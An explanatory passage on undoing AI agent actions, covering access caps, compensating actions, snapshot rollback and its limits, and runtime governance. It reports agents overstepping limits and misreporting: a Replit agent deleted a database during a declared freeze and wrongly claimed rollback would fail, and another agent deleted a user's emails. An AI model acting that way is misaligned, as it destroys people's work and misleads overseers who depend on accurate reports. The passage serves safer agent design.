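When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access. For example, it might let an agent read email but not send it. The shop could cap the agent's refunds at $300 a day and reconcile the accounts every evening. A faulty procedure could then cost the shop at most $300, provided that evening's reconciliation catches it. The cap has to be checked before each refund, so even a policy of acting first and checking later needs a simple checkpoint.

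Later systems undo actions automatically. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), the system saves the state before each attempted repair, lists its actions, and then uses a measure of severity to decide whether to keep or reverse the attempt. The only practical way to judge such a repair may be to try it and see whether the service recovers.

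*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) deals with actions that can't be reversed by restoring a saved state. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds that it can't book a car. Restoring the agent's files would leave the customer paying for both bookings. RAC instead runs *compensating actions*, which are new actions that offset earlier ones, such as cancelling the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards through its log, using a list that pairs actions with their compensating actions, and reports to the agent what it has undone.

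RAC uses fixed code for this procedure, whereas an earlier system, SagaLLM, relied on a model to plan the recovery. Perera and colleagues report that on complex problems RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better, and sometimes more, in both time and the amount of text the models processed.

If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This simplification would be dangerous in the refund shop. An email can't be unsent, so RAC would proceed as if it had never been sent. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification may need more work.

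### What an undo leaves behind

If the agent emails Davis a link to a file of every customer's address, the shop can delete the file and disable the link. That prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies people have already made. Similarly, the shop can send a correction to a message Davis has read, but Davis may have already acted on the original. In both cases, restoring a saved state of the shop's systems can't change what other people now know or have.

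Payments fall somewhere in between, because the shop depends on the bank to return the money and the bank may not do so. IT Brew (2026) reports on a product from the data-security company Rubrik that can "rewind" an agent's changes to files, databases and code from stored snapshots. A Rubrik manager told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company's systems are harder to undo.

Restoring a saved state can also destroy good work. If the agent damages the order database at 9:00 and the shop restores the 8:55 version at noon, the shop loses every order placed since 8:55. *DART* (2026) concludes that saved states are necessary but not enough, because software also needs a rule for deciding which rollbacks won't destroy later work that must be kept.

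Restarting an agent carries the opposite risk, because an agent that goes back to a point before the refund may pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists repeating irreversible actions among the dangers of a restart, and found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed provided any way to roll back. The shop can attach a unique number to each refund so that the payment provider ignores a second request with the same number.

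*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always roll back an agent's context, its memory of the run, by cutting it short, but can only partly undo the agent's effects on the outside world. Rolling back only the context is risky, as Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments with edited histories showed. If the shop can't recall a wrong email, it should leave the email in the agent's record, with a note that it was wrong.

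Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and recommends stronger real-time controls for them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether the shop could compensate for them, and the agent needs explicit authorisation for any action the shop couldn't compensate for.

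A deletion is irreversible only if nobody has kept a copy. Patil and colleagues suggest that software could save each email before an agent deletes it. Such copies could have limited the damage in February 2026, when Summer Yue's agent started deleting messages from her real inbox.

### A deleted database that came back

Agents cause this kind of damage fairly often. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study in which Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 16,586 reported issues and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents, 326 of them rated high or critical.

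The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, had declared a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced in The Stack, the agent deleted the project's entire database anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent called this a catastrophic failure and said it had destroyed months of work in seconds. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

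Lemkin tried it and recovered the data. The agent's claim that months of work were gone, the most widely repeated part of the story, was therefore wrong. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced new safeguards.

A checkpoint that enforced the freeze would have prevented the deletion and spared Lemkin the fright. After the deletion, though, recovery depended on the saved state rather than on what the agent said about it. Anyone relying on rollback should practise restoring the data before an emergency, because the agent may be wrong about whether it will work.

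Anyone restoring the data should also save a copy of the AI's conversation elsewhere first. The Stack describes Replit's rollback as reverting that conversation along with the edits and database changes made after the chosen point. Without a copy, they may lose the evidence needed to work out why the agent deleted the data.
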